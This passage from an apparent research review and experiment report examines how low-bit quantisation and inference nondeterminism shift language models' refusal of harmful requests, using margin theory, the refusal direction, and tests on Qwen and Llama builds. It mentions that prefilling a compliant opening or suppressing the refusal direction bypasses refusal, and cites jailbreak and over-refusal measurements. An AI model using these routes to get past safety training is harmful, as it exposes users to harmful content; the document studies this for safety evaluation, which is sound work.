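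The size of the error also depends on the input, and some texts appear to produce large errors under every method. Chang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on the same texts. Even so, two methods could produce equally large errors on a prompt but shift its margin in opposite directions.

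### Which decisions flip

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, worked out what to expect if the change in margin is random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is 16% when the margin is $\sigma$, 2.3% when it is $2\sigma$ and 0.1% when it is $3\sigma$.

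The formula was tested mainly on reward models, which give each reply a single score. A flip was counted when a 4-bit copy and the original model preferred different replies in a pair. Between 89% and 100% of flips had margins below $2\sigma$. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 combinations of model and rounding method. It was less accurate for language models that judge two replies by answering "A" or "B". One 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B changed 37.6% of its choices rather than the predicted 23.6%, because it also flipped choices with margins of $3\sigma$ to $5\sigma$.

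A chat model choosing between "Sorry" and "Sure" is more like these judges than like a reward model, so the formula may also underestimate flips in refusal. According to Kaya's summary, Razan and Shivam (2026) reached a similar result in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, which compared the effects of random weight noise and real 4-bit error on first-token margins. The noise model predicted too few flips, and the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model.

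NVFP4 also flips mostly low-confidence answers, but the pattern is weaker than in 8-bit formats. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports on two models that choose among fixed options. In one, the original gave its top choice a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and those questions accounted for 86% of the flips in the NVFP4 build and 98% of those in an 8-bit floating-point build. In the other, a 27-billion-parameter model, questions below the same threshold accounted for 79% of the NVFP4 flips. That NVFP4 build also flipped 28 of the 19,233 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident, whereas a common 4-bit integer build (Q4_K_M) flipped four. A large margin in the original therefore protects well, but not completely, against NVFP4 rounding.

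The number of flips depends heavily on the prompts. The small classifier in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) had a median margin of 5.7 on material like its training data, and 4-bit integer rounding changed 4.3% of its decisions there. On public test questions, its median margin was 0.7 and the same rounding changed 21.4% of its decisions. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) examined 50 quantised models in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* and found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. This predicts that refusals will change little on blunt requests, such as those in AdvBench, and more on jailbreaks and borderline requests.

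Quantisation should also change fewer decisions in larger models. With one 4-bit method, the share of decisions with margins below $2\sigma$ in Shewale and colleagues' Qwen3 reward models fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion, and the flip rate fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) argues, by the same reasoning, that quantisation should amplify existing faults more than it creates new ones, because a model that already makes a certain mistake fairly often probably has many decisions close to that mistake. The study concerned AI agents that call software tools. Quantisation increased one Gemma 4 model's tendency to invent plausible tool names. But a model's original failure rate was only a rough guide to how much quantisation would add. In two Qwen models with original failure rates of 0.26% and 0.38%, quantisation added 0.95 and 0.09 percentage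 points respectively. By analogy, a model that sometimes complies with harmful requests before quantisation deserves closer checking afterwards than one that never does.

### From margins to refusal rates

Two quantities describe a change in refusal across a set of prompts. Churn is the share of prompts whose label changes, in whichever direction, and shift is the change in the overall refusal rate. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives the flip rate from the number of decisions with margins close to zero. Applied to refusal, with $\Delta$ for the change in a prompt's margin and $\rho$ for the share of prompts per unit of margin near zero, the reasoning gives

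$$\text{churn} \approx \rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|, \qquad \text{shift} \approx \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta].$$

Suppose each unit of margin near zero contains 5% of prompts, and rounding raises half of the margins by 0.4 and lowers the other half by 0.8. The average size of the change is 0.6, so churn is 3%. The average change is −0.2, so the refusal rate falls by one percentage point. If rounding instead raised half of the margins by 0.6 and lowered the other half by 0.6, churn would still be 3%, but the refusal rate would stay the same.

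Felicio tested 19 language models on general text and exam questions. In a typical compressed copy, 50.4% of the changes at borderline positions narrowed the gap between the top two tokens, which suggests that compression has no general tendency to overturn a model's choices. The changes still may not cancel out for refusal, where one particular set of tokens competes with another. Felicio also found exact ties between the top two tokens at about 1% of steps in a typical case, because BF16 can represent scores only in fairly coarse increments. At a tie, the slightest change in the weights or the software can decide the token.

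Even noise that averages zero can shift the refusal rate if most prompts are on the same side of the boundary. Suppose the margins of harmful prompts are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so that the model refuses 97.7% of them. Adding independent noise with standard deviation 0.5 lowers the rate to 96.3%, because more refusals than acceptances are close enough to the boundary to flip. For harmless prompts with a mean margin of −2, the same noise raises over-refusal from 2.3% to 3.7%. If rounding only adds noise, the model should therefore refuse slightly fewer harmful requests and slightly more harmless ones, and its refusal rate should hardly change on prompts that it refuses about half the time.

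Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) describe a different effect in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Kaya's summary of the study, which covered sixteen models, quantisation shrinks decision margins rather than adding random noise, and it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *HiFA4* (2026) reports a similar narrowing when the attention calculations use the 4-bit HiFloat4 format directly. The gap between the top two answers shrank on two sets of test questions, even among questions that the original and both 4-bit versions answered correctly. Counting only those questions would tend to hide such an effect, since it excludes cases where the correct answer lost its lead.

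Shrinkage alone would never flip a greedy choice. If rounding multiplies every margin by 0.8, a margin of 2 becomes 1.6 and the refusing token still leads. But under sampling, the probability of refusing depends on the size of the margin. For a choice between two tokens at a temperature of 1, shrinking the margin from 2 to 1.6 lowers that probability from 88% to 83%, as would raising the temperature to 1.25. A prompt with a margin of −2 would be refused 17% of the time instead of 12%. Studies that use only greedy decoding could therefore miss part of the effect on deployed models. Felicio's balanced changes are compatible with shrinkage, because they concern margins below 1, where proportional shrinkage is small compared with other changes.

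Borderline refusals seem to flip more often than confident ones, and reversing the rounding error usually seems to reverse the shift. The margin argument requires both, but the first-order formula may still be a poor approximation for 4-bit errors. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that measures based on first and second derivatives underestimated the effect of quantisation on a model's loss (its prediction error) by orders of magnitude, and that such approximations were accurate only very close to the original weights. They may work better for margins, because training pushes the slope of the loss towards zero but not the slope of a margin. When Kaya scaled a real rounding error up and down, compliance changed almost in proportion.

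A guarantee for individual prompts is much harder to obtain than an estimate. Rounding cannot change the original choice if that choice's margin exceeds the largest change that rounding could cause. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) calculates a bound on this change by following the error through the layers of a model, but the bound is far too loose to be informative.

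### The first few tokens

A small change in the scores can matter more at the start of a reply than later. Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens, as Kaya reports. Prefilling, in which a user writes the opening of the model's reply, often bypasses refusal if that opening is compliant.

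Let $p$ be the probability that the model opens with a refusal, $r_1$ the probability that such a reply ends up refusing, and $r_0$ the probability that a reply with a compliant opening does so. The refusal rate is

$$R = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0.$$

If $r_1$ is 0.98 and $r_0$ is 0.10, a fall in $p$ from 0.90 to 0.85 lowers the refusal rate from 89.2% to 84.8%. Almost all of the change at the opening carries through to the finished replies. If the model reconsidered the request at every sentence, $r_1$ and $r_0$ would be nearly equal and the opening would hardly matter.

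If this argument is right, changing very few tokens could greatly change how often a model refuses. The rate could rise or fall, since an opening can flip from "Sure" to "Sorry" as easily as the reverse. Average measures of text quality could miss the problem, because a reply may contain hundreds of tokens and only the first few would determine whether the model refuses.

The first token is still an imperfect measure of refusal. "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be happy to help", and a model has several ways of refusing. A better margin compares all refusing openings $\mathcal{R}$ with all complying openings $\mathcal{C}$:

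$$m = \log \sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}} P(i) - \log \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} P(j)$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability of the whole opening, which may be several tokens long. Rounding can then leave every individual score close to its old value and still change $m$, if it slightly favours many openings on the same side.

If most changed labels came from replies whose openings had stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Rounding can also affect $r_0$, the chance that a model recovers after a compliant opening. In Kaya's experiment, one model's behaviour shifted only after a forced compliant opening, and another's shifted only when the model wrote its own opening, so changes at the first token cannot explain every case.

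### The refusal direction

The activations at a given point in a model can be treated as a vector. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusal depends largely on one direction in this vector space. Researchers usually estimate the direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts. The projection $\hat r \cdot h$ measures how strongly a prompt activates refusal, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $h$ is the prompt's activation vector. Suppressing the direction throughout the model makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

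Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared this direction before and after quantisation. According to Kaya, they found a cosine similarity above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ builds, where 1 means the two directions are identical. Refusal can change even when the similarity is exactly 1, because cosine similarity measures only the angle between two average directions.

Suppose harmful prompts have an average projection of 5 onto the refusal direction, harmless prompts average 1, and the model refuses when the projection exceeds 3. If rounding adds the same vector to every activation, and that vector has a projection of −1, the averages become 4 and 0. The difference between the group means is unchanged, so the cosine similarity between the directions before and after rounding is 1. But a harmful prompt whose projection was 3.5 now has 2.5, and the model complies. Rounding could also narrow the gap between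 the groups without rotating it, for example by changing the averages to 4 and 2, and the cosine similarity would still be 1.

The later layers also matter, because they turn the projection into token scores and rounding changes their weights too. An average over many prompts can hide large errors on individual prompts. Even a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees and leaves a perpendicular component 14% as long as the original vector.

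Measurements support this caution. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found cosine similarities above 0.97 in every quantised model whose direction he measured, including some that refused far less often than their originals. Kaya found that the projection moved even in builds whose behaviour stayed the same. An intact direction is clearly not sufficient for normal refusal, though it may be necessary.

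The effect of quantisation on refusal may depend more on where refusal sits among the activations. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* examines models whose refusals collapse when the key-value cache uses fewer bits, in one case with only a 3% rise in perplexity. In its account, the collapse depends on whether the channels (positions in the activation vector) that carry refusal coincide with the outliers that the quantiser has to accommodate. Whether refusal lies close to a single direction or is spread over several depends on the model's post-training, not its architecture.

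In a block format, an outlier in the same block as a refusal channel could cause a weak refusal signal to round to zero. This would usually make the model comply more often, and the effect should be largest where refusal depends on a few channels. Moving those channels into blocks without outliers would test this explanation. If refusal did not recover, something else must have caused the loss.

### Small updates and coarse steps

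Finally, quantisation might undo safety tuning if the tuning moves weights by much less than a rounding step, because each weight will then usually round to the same level as it did before tuning. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that knowledge a model had been trained to forget could return after 4-bit rounding.

A similar explanation appears in an online discussion, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*. R1-1776 is a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that Perplexity fine-tuned to answer politically sensitive questions. One participant suggested that the fine-tuning had moved the weights by less than a quantisation step, so rounding undid it. The explanation depends on how far the weights actually moved, which the participant wanted to see.

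If this argument is right, quantisation should return a model to its behaviour before its latest training. R1-1776 should refuse more often, while an ordinary safety-tuned chat model should refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often. The effect should be stronger at 4 bits than at 8 because the rounding steps are larger.

However, most updates being smaller than a step does not mean that rounding removes them on average. Suppose the levels are whole numbers and tuning adds 0.01 to each weight. A weight of 0.30 becomes 0.31 and rounds to 0 either way, so its update disappears. A weight of 0.495 becomes 0.505 and rounds to 1 instead of 0, so its update becomes a hundred times larger. If the weights are spread evenly between levels, 1% of them cross a midpoint in this way. In general, for a step $s$ and an update $\delta$ smaller than $s$, the change $D$ in the rounded weight satisfies

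$$P(D = s) = \frac{\delta}{s}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \delta, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(D) = \sqrt{\delta(s-\delta)}.$$

With a step of 1 and an update of 0.01, the average change is exactly 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. The same reasoning works approximately for the unevenly spaced levels of MXFP4 and NVFP4. Fewer weights cross the midpoint of the wide gap between 4 and 6, but each one that does moves by 2.

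A layer adds up the effects of many weights. Suppose an output depends on 4,096 weights, each with an input of size 1, and tuning moves each weight by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output. Without rounding, the update adds 41 to the output. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, they add noise with a standard deviation of about 18, so the update mostly survives. If the updates were ten times smaller, they would add only 4, well below the noise. The rounded model could then behave very differently from the tuned one, but the noise would strengthen the effect of tuning as often as it weakened it.

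This calculation fails if the weights were already on the grid before tuning. When someone fine-tunes a 4-bit model and then rounds it with the same scales, every weight that moved less than halfway to its neighbouring level returns to its old value. A participant in the R1-1776 discussion noted that DeepSeek had trained R1 in an 8-bit format, so rounding might partly restore the original model. But 8-bit levels are much finer than 4-bit ones, and many of them fall between 4-bit levels, so a 4-bit copy would not recover the old weights exactly.

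Unlearned knowledge could return even if rounding does not erase the weight updates. Training may leave the knowledge in place and suppress it through a fragile adjustment that any large enough disturbance would disrupt. Random noise of the same size as the rounding error would then bring the knowledge back too, whereas returning to the old weights would require the specific pattern of rounding. Researchers could also distinguish the two explanations by measuring whether the tuned model's rounded weights are closer to the untuned model's rounded weights than expected from the calculation for evenly spread weights.

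If refusal were similarly delicate, random noise should weaken it, but Kaya's matched random errors had an average effect close to zero. Tests with harmless prompts also count against a general return to the untuned model, because such a return should reduce over-refusal. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports significant changes in over-refusal in four models at 4 bits, with two increases and two decreases. The refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts fell by 15.2 percentage points in Qwen2.5 1.5B, as the argument predicts, but rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B.

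## Measured changes in model output under low precision

Rounding can change a model's replies even without quantisation. The same BF16 model can produce different replies to the same prompt on another chip, or when the server is handling a different number of requests. A comparison between an original model and its 4-bit version usually includes some of this variation, so it helps to know how large the variation is.

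### Why the order of addition matters

A chip rounds each intermediate sum, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart, so any sum less than 0.0039 above 1 rounds back to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 0.0016 + 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, which has 23 mantissa bits compared with BF16's seven, both orders give the same answer.

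A single dot product in a language model can have thousands of terms. To save time, the chip splits them into groups, adds up the groups in parallel and then combines the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Someone who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get different replies if the number of other requests in the batch changes.

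In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a blog post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that identified varying batch size as the main cause of nondeterministic model output. Batch size varies unpredictably because it follows the load on the server. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing, in which parts of a chip may finish in an unpredictable order. In passages quoted by Willison (2025), the company points out that a typical pass through a language model contains no additions whose order depends on which part finishes first.

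The remedy is to use batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs with ordinary routines, but only one with batch-invariant routines. It puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%, which is one reason a hosting company might not want it.

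### From one token to a different reply

Yuan and colleagues show how such a small difference can change the rest of a reply. In their example, two runs of a model on the same question produced identical text up to a point where the likeliest next words were "know" and "have". One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. These probabilities imply a gap of 0.125 between the two words' scores in the first run and almost none in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them would explain the change. Greedy decoding then added "know" to one reply and "have" to the other, so the replies would have differed from then on even if all later arithmetic had been exact.

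The full experiment ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of NVIDIA chip, two or four chips, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On the MATH500 maths problems, more than 90% of its replies diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

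Differently worded replies often reach the same answer, and on MATH500 the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the twelve set-ups was only 1.0 percentage point. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, it was 9.2 points, which is less than three problems but larger than many of the differences that researchers report between models. Reply length also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5 7B, which does not write out long reasoning. Part of this difference comes from the test's token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

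Sampling several replies and averaging the scores makes the result more stable. When Yuan and colleagues ran the reasoning model in BF16, its average accuracy on AIME had a standard deviation across set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.4 points with 64. Running everything in FP32 also helps, but it doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

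The choice of software can have a similar effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched between two routines for the same attention calculation and changed nothing else. The switch changed the text of 55% of Qwen3 8B's replies to 256 school maths problems from the GSM8K test, whereas repeated runs with the same routine differed in fewer than 1% of cases. The switch changed 39% of replies for Llama 3.1 8B and 43% for Mistral 7B. Verma also cites a 2026 survey in which Pape and colleagues ran identical weights in different inference programs. The success rate of jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points, although some of the differences between programs came from their default settings, not their arithmetic.

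### How long a quantised copy stays on the same text

Developers often measure how closely a quantised copy follows its original by giving both the same text and counting how often they would choose the same next token. If they agree with probability $a$ at each step, and disagreements are independent, a greedy reply of $n$ tokens stays identical with probability

$$P(\text{identical}) = a^n.$$

If each token matches the original independently with probability 96.8%, the agreement figure from *Beam Model Technical Report*, about one 100-token reply in 25 would match word for word ($0.968^{100} \approx 0.04$). Half of replies would have diverged by about the twenty-first token.

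Disagreements are not fully independent, because they cluster where two tokens have almost equal scores, and some prompts produce many more near-ties than others. Suppose the two versions always agree on half of the prompts and agree on 93.6% of tokens on the rest. The average is still 96.8%, but about half of all 100-token replies would now be identical. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how quickly small differences add up, and it does not measure whether the altered replies differ in meaning. Most divergences are probably harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore".

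Top-token agreement also does not measure changes in the other tokens' probabilities, which matter when the software samples. *ReSET* gives an example from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in NVFP4. At one step in a calculation, the correct word, "three", was still the most likely, but "four" had gained enough probability that sampling sometimes picked it, and the rest of the working followed from the wrong number. Lowering the temperature at steps where one token should be far more likely than the rest, such as digits and operators, recovered some of the lost accuracy. The argument about shrinking margins predicts this kind of effect.

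### Accuracy losses in MXFP4 and NVFP4

Early work on quantisation usually judged a compressed model by its accuracy on standard tests. In 2024 Dutta and colleagues found that even when a compressed model has almost the same accuracy as the original, many of its answers can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They called these changes "flips".

Accuracy itself often falls in the newer 4-bit formats. Castro and colleagues converted Llama 3.1 8B to W4A4 in three formats, and the table gives the model's accuracy in per cent after plain rounding to the nearest level. The integer format had a 16-bit scale for every 32 numbers, so it used as many bits per number as NVFP4.

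| Test | Original | NVFP4 | 4-bit integer | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.8 | 68.3 | 66.0 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.1 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 67.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 80.0 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 74.0 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 77.9 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 73.2 |
| Average | 78.9 | 74.7 | 73.1 | 69.3 |

Under MXFP4, the model's score fell by 17 points on GSM8K but by fewer than 5 on WinoGrande. A GSM8K maths problem takes several steps, and an error in one of them can make the answer wrong, whereas a WinoGrande question only requires a choice between two options. Rounding the weights and rounding the activations each caused roughly half of the loss. Quantising only the weights should therefore lower this model's scores considerably less than the table shows.

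Larger models generally lost less of their original score. With plain rounding to NVFP4, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters kept 84% of its score and one with 70 billion kept 99%. In MXFP4 the figures were 68% and 97%. The loss also varied by model family. In NVFP4, Qwen3 8B kept 99% of its score and the Llama model of the same size kept 95%.

Verma compared Llama 3.1 8B with a ready-made NVFP4 build, using 200 questions per test and five random seeds. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 82.0% on GSM8K and from 57.7% to 56.4% on MMLU. The 3.8-point loss on GSM8K is more than twice the variation between seeds, but the 1.3-point loss on MMLU is within it. Castro and colleagues' NVFP4 builds lost 6.7 points on GSM8K with plain rounding and 2.5 with GPTQ, so Verma's result is about what one would expect from an ordinary build.

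Low precision sometimes harms other abilities more than maths. Luo and colleagues, who propose the rival HiFloat4 format, tested LongCat, a model with 560 billion parameters, in NVFP4. Its score fell by 20 points on MMLU but by less than half a point on GSM8K. The MMLU result is also a clear exception to the rule that large models are safe to quantise. In another of Verma's comparisons, an integer build of Qwen3 14B did about as well as the original on MMLU and GSM8K but solved five fewer of 164 programming problems. An integer build of Mistral 7B showed no such loss. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a build has kept its other abilities or, presumably, its refusal behaviour.

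The worst result in Luo and colleagues' paper came from converting Mistral 7B to NVFP4 without the tensor scale. The model's average score on eight tests fell from 73.5% to 32.7%, close to random guessing, and its score on predicting the last word of a passage fell from 75% to zero. Restoring the tensor scale brought the average back to 72.1%. Mistral's numbers span an unusually wide range, so the block scales alone could not cover them. The other three small models lost only 1 to 3 points without the tensor scale, so an engineer who tested only those would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

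### Replies that never end

Short tests can also miss faults that appear only in long replies. In *QUASAR*, Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026) converted the reasoning model Qwen3.5 9B to NVFP4 W4A4 with GPTQ. Given the same text, the quantised model and the original chose the same next token 94.5% of the time. But the quantised model averaged 39.4% on ten difficult tests, compared with 60.9% for the original. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems fell from 74.5% to 29.9%. On RULER, which mostly asks the model to find information in a long text, accuracy rose slightly, from 90.1% to 91.3%.

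The share of the build's replies that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without finishing rose from 13.9% to 41.1% on MATH500, and from 71.5% to 96.1% on a set of C++ programming problems. Under the same treatment, the older Qwen3 8B's average fell by only 3.8 points, and its share of unfinished MATH500 replies stayed at 0.5%.

Counathe and colleagues also made a build of Qwen3.5 9B with ordinary quantisation-aware training, in which the model learned to reproduce the original's token probabilities. Its next-token agreement was 94.2%, slightly lower than the GPTQ build's, but it averaged 52.6% on the difficult tests and left only 16.0% of MATH500 replies unfinished. Token agreement would therefore have ranked the two builds in the wrong order. One likely reason is that the agreement test supplies the preceding text, so the model never continues from its own mistakes. In a real reply, a model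 that starts repeating itself may continue until it reaches the limit. The paper promotes a training method, and a more careful post-training conversion might have done better than its GPTQ build, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The limit on reply length also affects the score. Verma found that Qwen3 8B scored 52% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 93% with 1,024, because the lower limit cut off more than half of its replies. If quantisation makes a model's replies longer, a tight limit will lower its score even if its ability is unchanged. A safety test can also give a wrong result when it cuts off a reply before the harmful part, as happened with some replies in Kaya's experiment.

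### Churn and shift

Most of these results are averages, which show the net change but not how many individual answers changed. Verma measured both for prefix caching, in which the server stores its intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them for other prompts that begin the same way. Caching should not affect the answers, but on five sets of 200 GSM8K questions it changed the text of 46.9% of Qwen3 8B's replies. About 1.5% of the answers went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right.

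Churn, the total of the changes in both directions, was therefore 2.9%, but the shift was a loss of only 0.1 percentage points. For refusal, let $\ell$ be the share of prompts that the original refuses and the build answers, and $g$ the share that the original answers and the build refuses. Then

$$\text{churn} = g + \ell, \qquad \text{shift} = g - \ell.$$

A change in wording counts towards neither unless it changes the label, which is why caching could alter almost half of the replies but fewer than 3% of the results.

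Churn also determines how much evidence there is for a shift. Suppose a build changes the label on 20 of 200 harmful prompts, with 14 going from refusal to compliance and 6 the other way. The refusal rate falls by 4 percentage points, but if each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. If instead only 8 labels changed, all from refusal to compliance, the rate would also fall by 4 points, but the chance of a split this uneven would be under 1%. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a study reports only the two refusal rates.

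Changing the batch size or the attention routine can also flip labels, so high churn does not by itself show that quantisation is responsible. Researchers can measure how much churn is normal by running the original twice under slightly different conditions and comparing the results. A build can be less safe than its original when the shift is zero. For example, if it newly refuses ten mildly rude requests and newly answers ten requests for help with a weapon, the refusal rate stays the same.

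## A controlled experiment on refusal in 4-bit copies

In November 2026 Kaya measured churn and shift in refusal in three small chat models and then looked for the cause. Rounding to 4 bits changes a model's weights in a particular pattern. A shift in refusal could depend on that pattern, or any change of the same size might have the same effect. To find out which, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with artificial errors of equal size.

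### Models, prompts and labels

The models are the chat versions of Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Kaya converted each BF16 original with MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, and did all the work on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The main build uses MLX's default 4-bit format, an integer format that has a scale and an offset for every 64 weights and takes 4.5 bits per weight. Other builds use 8 bits, MXFP4, smaller groups of 32 weights, or a mixture of 4-bit and 6-bit layers. All the MLX builds quantise only the weights.

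Kaya tested refusal in two ways. In the supplied-opening test, the model received one of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and then continued that reply. Every build of a model continued the same eight tokens. The test measures how far refusal depends on a reply's first tokens, since a model that can still refuse after a compliant opening will stop complying. In the jailbreak test, the model wrote its own opening in reply to harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. Kaya used 200 of these prompts for exploration and kept another 400 for the test. To measure over-refusal, Kaya used XSTest's 250 safe questions and 210 harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

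All the main comparisons use greedy decoding and stop each reply at 128 tokens. In the supplied-opening test, 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5 replies reached this limit. Kaya raised it to 384 tokens on a subset of 150 prompts. The shift in Qwen2.5 went from +4.0 to +6.0 percentage points, and the shift in Llama on jailbreak prompts stayed at −10.7, so the short limit does not seem to have caused either effect.

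The main judge, Qwen2.5 14B, labelled each reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent. It was a 4-bit model from the same family as one of the models it judged. Shewale and colleagues found that rounding changes the verdicts of such judges, so a 16-bit judge might have labelled some replies differently. Kaya used the same judge for every build. Llama Guard 3 separately labelled replies as safe or unsafe.

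Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, each with one reply from the original and one from the 4-bit build, without knowing which was which. These were all 250 pairs on which the judge had given the two replies different labels and 150 random pairs from the rest. The judge agreed only moderately with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.50 for Qwen2.5, 0.60 for Llama and 0.52 for Qwen3. Kaya was the only annotator, so nobody knows how far a second person would have agreed. The jailbreak test has no human labels.

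Kaya fixed the main tests and the rules for interpreting them before the data they apply to. The plan was recorded as dated entries in a private repository rather than a public registry, so outsiders have to ask for the history. The paper lists the departures from the plan, including one that affects the human labels. The plan called for labelling 100 more pairs if agreement with the judge was poor, but Kaya did not label them.

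### The 8-bit build as a baseline

Kaya first generated 100 replies twice from the same BF16 weights, for both Qwen2.5 and Llama. The text was identical in both runs, so the software added no variation.

The 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. But in the supplied-opening test, only 8% of Qwen2.5's replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3's matched the original model's word for word. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts respectively. These changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the share of harmful replies moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, none of which was distinguishable from zero.

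Churn alone does not show a net effect on refusal. Someone who counted only changed labels would conclude that 8-bit rounding affects refusal in about one prompt in ten. At 4 bits, churn roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Kaya therefore bases each conclusion on the shift and compares it with the 8-bit shift.

An 8-bit build is still a slightly altered model. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, 8-bit builds of two models changed between 0.9% and 2.1% of 2,400 decisions, while restarting a server with identical settings changed at most 0.9%. An 8-bit comparison measures the effect of a small change in the weights, so the original model has to be run again to measure how much results vary when nothing changes. Kaya's one doubtful 8-bit result came from llama.cpp, another program for running models. In that program, the 8-bit Llama complied with jailbreak prompts 2.8 percentage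 points less often than the BF16 version, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

Sampling produces as much disagreement as 4-bit rounding. At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. A user comparing single replies in this test could hardly have told the 4-bit Llama from the original.

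### Opposite shifts in the integer 4-bit builds

When given eight tokens to continue from, Qwen2.5's default 4-bit build produced harmful content more often than the original model. The judge rated 18.0% of the original's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit build's as harmful, an increase of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). With Llama Guard's ratings, the increase was 11.0 points.

The human labels gave an estimate of +19.4 points, with an interval from +6.0 to +33.4. Among the pairs on which the judge's labels differed, only the build's reply was harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9. That net difference of 25 prompts accounts for 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from 50 randomly chosen pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label. In the largest group, where the judge had found neither reply harmful, each labelled pair represented almost 16 prompts,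 or 2.8 points. A handful of pairs therefore determined most of the estimate, so the labels are poor evidence of the shift's size, though they are good evidence that it is positive.

Llama and Qwen3 did not shift in this test. By the judge's labels, Llama's rate was unchanged and Qwen3's fell by 1.6 points. The human estimates were +0.7 points for Llama and −4.0 points for Qwen3.

The jailbreak test gave a different result. The original Llama complied with 45.0% of the 400 prompts and its 4-bit build with 34.8%, a fall of 10.3 points. The 8-bit build's fall of 1.3 points was within the margin of error. The share of the 4-bit build's replies that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe was also 7.2 points lower, and its compliance on SORRY-Bench fell by 5.0 points. On the jailbreak prompts, compliance fell by 2.3 points for Qwen2.5 and rose by 3.8 for Qwen3, but neither change was significant after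 correction.

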